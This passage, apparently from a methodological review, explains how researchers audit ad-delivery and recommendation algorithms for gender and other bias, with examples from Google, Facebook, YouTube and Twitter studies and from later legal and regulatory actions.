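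The experiment rules out one version of the Barrett Group's account. All 1,000 browsers behaved identically, so Google could not have inferred from their browsing that the male ones were older or richer. However, Google's system could have learned from real users that men are more often highly paid executives and applied this to any browser marked male. The gender setting would then have determined who saw the advertisement, even though the advertiser never mentioned gender.

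Datta and colleagues also bought advertisements to see what Google would allow. They aimed one at interests more common among men, and in about 24 hours Google showed it more than 23,000 times, 75 per cent of the time to men. Google's review process also did not seem to stop job advertisements that explicitly targeted one gender. The Barrett Group could therefore have caused the difference deliberately, but these tests are no evidence that it did.

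### Placing advertisements instead of creating users

An auditor using a test account chooses the user and observes which advertisements arrive. In an advertiser-side experiment, the auditor buys an advertisement and observes which users receive it. As the buyer, the auditor knows exactly what the advertiser asked for, which someone running test accounts cannot see.

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries promoting information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They asked Facebook to show it to all adults. It appeared about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women.

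Women did not seem less interested than men, since they clicked on 0.167 per cent of showings and men on 0.131 per cent. They did not use Facebook less either. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore looked for an explanation in competition between advertisers. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more per click for women than for men, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents. In data from an online retailer, women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket, which may explain the higher bids.

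The researchers call their evidence on competition "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they could not observe the auctions or change what other advertisers bid. A smaller test on Instagram was even harder to interpret. The advertisement appeared 9,595 times to men and 1,560 times to women, but men there also clicked more often, so either clicks or prices could explain the gap.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested competition more directly by running the same advertisement on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of men among the people reached was above 55 per cent with very low budgets and below 45 per cent with high ones. One would expect this if women cost more to reach and advertisers with little money lose the auctions for them.

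The team then held competition constant by running different advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Rival bids and the mix of people online would affect all of them equally, so if Facebook ignored their content, they should all reach a similar mix of people, though not necessarily half men and half women. Instead, an advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75 per cent male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience more than 90 per cent female. Among job advertisements, those for lumber workers reached up to 90 per cent men and those for supermarket cashiers up to 85 per cent women.

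Two results count against the explanation that Facebook was simply following the clicks each advertisement attracted. The gender difference was present from the start of each run. When the researchers swapped the pictures in the bodybuilding and cosmetics advertisements after six and a half hours, the gender mix reversed within an hour, although how often men and women clicked did not change significantly.

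For a stricter test, the team made pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the image data remained in the file. The ads targeted all American adults. Whether or not people could see the pictures, the audience was about 60 per cent male for stereotypically masculine pictures and about 45 per cent male for feminine ones. Because viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, Facebook's software must have classified the images and chosen the audience accordingly.

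A platform could reply that men and women differ in their qualifications for some jobs. The Intercept (2021) describes a later study that addressed this objection by using advertisements for delivery drivers at Domino's and Instacart, which require similar qualifications. Most Domino's drivers are men and most Instacart drivers are women, and Facebook still distributed the advertisements according to gender.

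Even with these experiments, it can be hard to say who is responsible. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 31 weeks of campaigns for an agency that wanted to reach people equitably. The campaign set to maximise clicks consistently reached more men, who also clicked more often. The campaign set to maximise conversions, meaning responses the advertiser wants beyond a click, did not consistently favour either gender. The imbalance resulted from both the agency's choice of goal and the platform's way of pursuing it.

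The Facebook experiments show that a large gender difference can arise without an advertiser asking for one, but they can't establish what happened on Google in 2014. Changing the budget on Facebook moved the share of men by about 10 percentage points, whereas in the AdFisher experiment, 87 per cent of the browsers that received the more common coaching advertisement were set to male. Competition as strong as on Facebook would probably not explain a gap that large, though the price difference on Google may have been greater.

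### Intent and liability

An advertiser might target high earners to keep women away, or because only high earners can afford its service. The same people could see the advertisement in both cases, so auditors cannot use test accounts to distinguish the two motives.

A breach of the law does not always require intent. Datta and colleagues explain that American law forbids covered organisations from publishing job advertisements that indicate a preference for one sex, and that courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand the advertisement. They cite a 1983 case in which a court found a violation even though the person placing the advertisements only wanted the best response and had judged from experience which sex would be more interested. A system that learns from past clicks makes a similar prediction about who will be interested.

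Who was responsible still matters because different rules apply to different parties. The federal ban on discriminatory job advertisements applies to employers, employment agencies and labour organisations, so Datta and colleagues thought neither Google nor the Barrett Group was likely to be liable. The equivalent rule for housing applies more widely. But Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others create, may shield a platform. Datta and colleagues argue that a platform loses this protection if it directs advertisements towards or away from a protected group without the advertiser's instructions. To apply this argument, a court would need to know what the advertiser had requested, which AdFisher could not observe.

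### Direct use, proxies and inference

Even if an auditor knows that a platform alone is responsible for a gender difference, the platform could have produced it in several ways. It might use a person's declared gender, use a proxy (a feature associated with gender, such as an interest in cosmetics), or infer gender from behaviour and act on the guess. The last two overlap, since a model that predicts clicks from thousands of browsing habits may in effect reconstruct gender without anyone defining it as a category.

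How an effect arises matters when someone tries to stop it. Under a civil rights settlement, Facebook removed the option to target certain advertisements by age or gender, but ProPublica reported that their audiences could still skew towards men or younger workers. *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* argues that discrimination should be measured by which people an advertiser targets, regardless of the attributes it uses to select them.

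Auditors can separate some routes by varying a declared attribute and behaviour independently. Suppose four groups of test accounts receive these shares of advertisements for executive jobs:

| | Browsing typical of men | Browsing typical of women |
|---|---|---|
| Declared male | 30% | 12% |
| Declared female | 28% | 10% |

Changing the declared gender makes a 2-point difference, while changing the browsing makes an 18-point difference. Real men and women browse differently, so they would see different job advertisements, but an auditor who varied only the declared gender might conclude that they see nearly the same ones. Even the full table doesn't show whether the platform infers gender from browsing or advertisers target interests that happen to be more common among men.

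Another way to identify a route is to block it. If the effect then disappears, it probably depended on that route. The transparent pictures did this by preventing viewers from reacting to an image while leaving it available to Facebook's software.

Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, applied the idea to news reading. Many news websites use Google services, such as visitor statistics or embedded videos, that can report a visit to Google. Google owns YouTube, so reading an article on one of these sites could influence YouTube's recommendations.

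Each test account in the study was a fresh browser profile, not logged in to Google. It first watched a sports video, because YouTube would not otherwise show any recommendations on its homepage. Most groups then visited 20 news articles a day for five days. One group's articles came from a set that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had marked as misinformation, four groups read outlets with different political leanings, and a control group read nothing. The researchers ran the experiment in Chrome, which allowed tracking, and in Brave, which blocked it. The effect that depends on tracking is then

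(change after reading in Chrome) − (change after reading in Brave)

To measure the change, they converted each video's title and transcript, and each false claim in PolitiFact's records, into a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. They compared two lists, a and b, by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In early results from 100 accounts, similarity to the false claims rose by 0.0134 in Chrome and did not rise in Brave, which is consistent with the idea that the effect came through tracking.

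The evidence is still thin. Chouaki and colleagues report no confidence interval or significance test, and give no separate figure for the control group. A video that debunks a claim may resemble the claim as closely as one that repeats it. Similarity might also rise if recommendations moved from sport to news in general. The accounts that read ordinary news could help test this, but the researchers have left their analysis of political leaning for later work.

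Changing the browser changes more than the tracking. YouTube may detect Brave, or Brave's protections may interfere with how YouTube recognises returning visitors. A cleaner test would use one browser throughout and block the trackers for a random half of the accounts.

### From invented users to real ones

A sound experiment measures an effect on the accounts that the auditor created. The average effect on a real population depends on how many users of each type it contains:

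average effect = Σ (share of users of type k × effect on type k)

Suppose that declaring a gender changes the share of job advertisements by 10 percentage points for an account with no history, but has no effect on an account with years of history because the platform has already inferred the user's gender. If 2 per cent of real users have no history and the rest have years of it, the average effect is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 points. An audit that used only new accounts would report 10. If a platform instead needs months of behaviour before it treats two kinds of user differently, short-lived accounts will understate the difference that real users experience.

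Richer personas may help, but they can introduce errors. *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people test their suspicions about advertisements with personas written by a language model. The versions of each persona differ mainly in one attribute, such as age. Expert reviewers found the personas consistent and credible, but noticed some stereotyping and invented details. If the model gives the older version an interest in cruises and the younger one an interest in video games, the two will see different advertisements even if the platform ignores age.

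Even an effect that occurs among real users may not matter to them. An extra job advertisement makes little difference to someone who never reads advertisements, but it could change someone else's career. Test accounts don't apply for jobs or change their opinions, so auditors need other evidence to establish this kind of harm.

### What real users' records add

Records from real users can show whether an effect found with test accounts also appears in ordinary use. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* used records that Milli and colleagues collected from 806 Americans in February 2023, which included each person's algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds from the same moment. The advantage it found for right-leaning authors agrees with the test-account audits of X during the 2024 election, and makes it less likely that the audits' finding came from the test accounts' artificial behaviour.

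The evidence conflicts on other points. Bandy and Diakopoulos's test accounts saw more from niche partisan accounts in Twitter's algorithmic feed, and less from sources popular with both sides. *Rabble-Rousers* instead found the algorithmic feed less divided by party. It measured how far users who saw the same authors also shared the same politics, on a scale where 0 means no relationship, and reported 0.15 for the chronological feed and 0.06 for the algorithmic one.

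The two studies took place about three years apart, when the platform had different owners, so both could be right. The measure may also partly reflect Elon Musk's greater prominence in the algorithmic feed. Any two users who saw one of Musk's posts counted as connected, so a few very prominent authors can make a feed look less divided even if the rest of the feed is just as divided.

The findings on political content also differ. In November 2024, Morosini and colleagues ran test accounts that received more political posts in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Among the real users in 2023, authors who posted more about politics tended to lose visibility. The election might explain the difference, or it might come from counting posts in one case and measuring authors' visibility in the other.

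Data from real users have limits too. About 77 per cent of the 806 participants leaned left, the records cover only 17 days, and the analysis shows associations, not causes. But unlike test accounts, real users can report preferences to compare with their feeds. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed contained more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents, which users did not necessarily say they preferred.

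Real users can also reveal targeting that an auditor would not think to test for. Iordanou, Kourtellis and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond content analysis*, built a browser extension that reported the advertisements its users encountered. It classed an advertisement as targeted if one person saw it on unusually many websites and unusually few other people saw it. In a trial with 100 users, it correctly identified 78 per cent of targeted advertisements and 87 per cent of untargeted ones. It also found targeted advertisements that had no obvious connection to the user's interests, which a test account built around a particular interest could easily miss.

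The extension shows that an advertisement was probably targeted, but not which input led to it. An auditor could use its records to find suspicious advertisements and then run test accounts to look for the cause.

### What a null result can hide

When an audit finds no effect, the platform may never have received the signal, the audit may have had too few accounts to detect one, or opposite effects on different types of user may have cancelled out.

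Opposing causes can also cancel each other out within one campaign. In *Into the Unknown*, women converted at a slightly higher rate than men, so the campaign for conversions should have favoured them, but it did not do so consistently. If women also cost more to reach, the two effects could have offset each other, and an auditor who saw only the final audience would have missed both.

Errors in identifying people make real differences look smaller. American platforms rarely tell advertisers the race of the people they reach, so auditors often infer it from names and addresses. Suppose one advertisement reaches an audience that is 60 per cent Black and another reaches one that is 40 per cent Black, and the auditor misclassifies a fifth of each racial group. The measured shares are

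0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%

The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12, so detecting it takes almost three times as many people. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) shows in simulations that uncorrected errors of this kind can make an audit miss a real difference. It proposes estimating the error rates from people whose race is known, then adjusting the result.

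Lambrecht and Tucker's study contains another misleading null. They paid an average of $0.12086 per click for men and $0.12087 for women, but this doesn't rule out a difference in price, because they set the same maximum bid for both and an advertiser pays only for the auctions it wins. Suppose the maximum is 20 cents. Clicks from three men cost 10, 12 and 14 cents, while clicks from four women cost 10, 14, 40 and 50 cents. The advertiser wins the clicks from all three men and two of the women, and pays an average of 12 cents for each gender.

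A null result excludes only the effects that lie outside its confidence interval. Lambrecht and Tucker tested whether the gender gap reflected women's position in each country. In countries without high female participation in the labour market, the advertisement reached about 209 fewer women than men per age group. In countries with high participation, the gap was 59 people larger, with a standard error of 64. The difference is not significant, but its 95 per cent interval runs from a gap about a third smaller to one almost 90 per cent larger. When they counted showings instead of people, two of their five national comparisons were significant, in opposite directions. The data give little support to a simple cultural explanation but do not exclude one.

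Researchers who compare intervals by eye can also miss an effect. Suppose one advertisement's audience is 50 per cent men and another's is 55 per cent, each with a 99 per cent margin of error of 3 points. The intervals overlap, yet the difference is significant at the 1 per cent level, because the margin for the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. Ali and colleagues warn against treating overlapping intervals as proof that two audiences are the same.

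### When proof of an effect is enough

A regulator or journalist often needs to know only that an effect exists. If changing a gender setting changes which jobs a person sees, a regulator has reason to demand the bids, targeting choices and internal tests that would explain it. An auditor without legal powers cannot get these, so it makes little sense to require a full explanation before an inquiry begins. The *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation of TikTok, for example, drew official attention although it left much about the algorithm unexplained.

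The clearest legal results have come from experiments that placed advertisements, not from test accounts. When the US housing department sued Facebook, the company replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system contributed to discrimination. Ali and colleagues then published experiments of this kind, and Imana and colleagues report that these became a starting point for a Justice Department lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's owner.

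In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted that research by the campaign group Global Witness into Facebook's job advertisements established a presumption of indirect discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. Dotto reported for CNN that the institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. The French rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to act, as HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports. Meta rejected the French ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

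An accusation needs more specific evidence the more specific it is. Imana and colleagues argue that earlier audits were not enough for regulators to bring discrimination claims against platforms, because they did not run paired advertisements and so could not rule out competition or differences in who was online as causes. A test-account audit that cannot separate the platform's effect from its advertisers' has the same weakness, so it can justify questioning both but not a finding against either.

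Choosing a remedy also requires knowing the cause. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct the imbalance they had measured by running separate campaigns for men and women. Facebook refused because a rule meant to prevent discrimination barred job advertisements from targeting one gender, so they could not offset the effect of competition this way.

The Justice Department's case led to a settlement in 2022, under which Meta agreed to bring the audience for each housing advertisement closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. The settlement measures the gap in showings:

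variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, and an advertisement appears 600 times to men and 400 times to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 per cent. Showing the advertisement another 200 times to women who had already seen it would reduce the variance to zero without reaching any more women.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's new system and one without. The system reduced the variance, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The team also tried dividing the advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.
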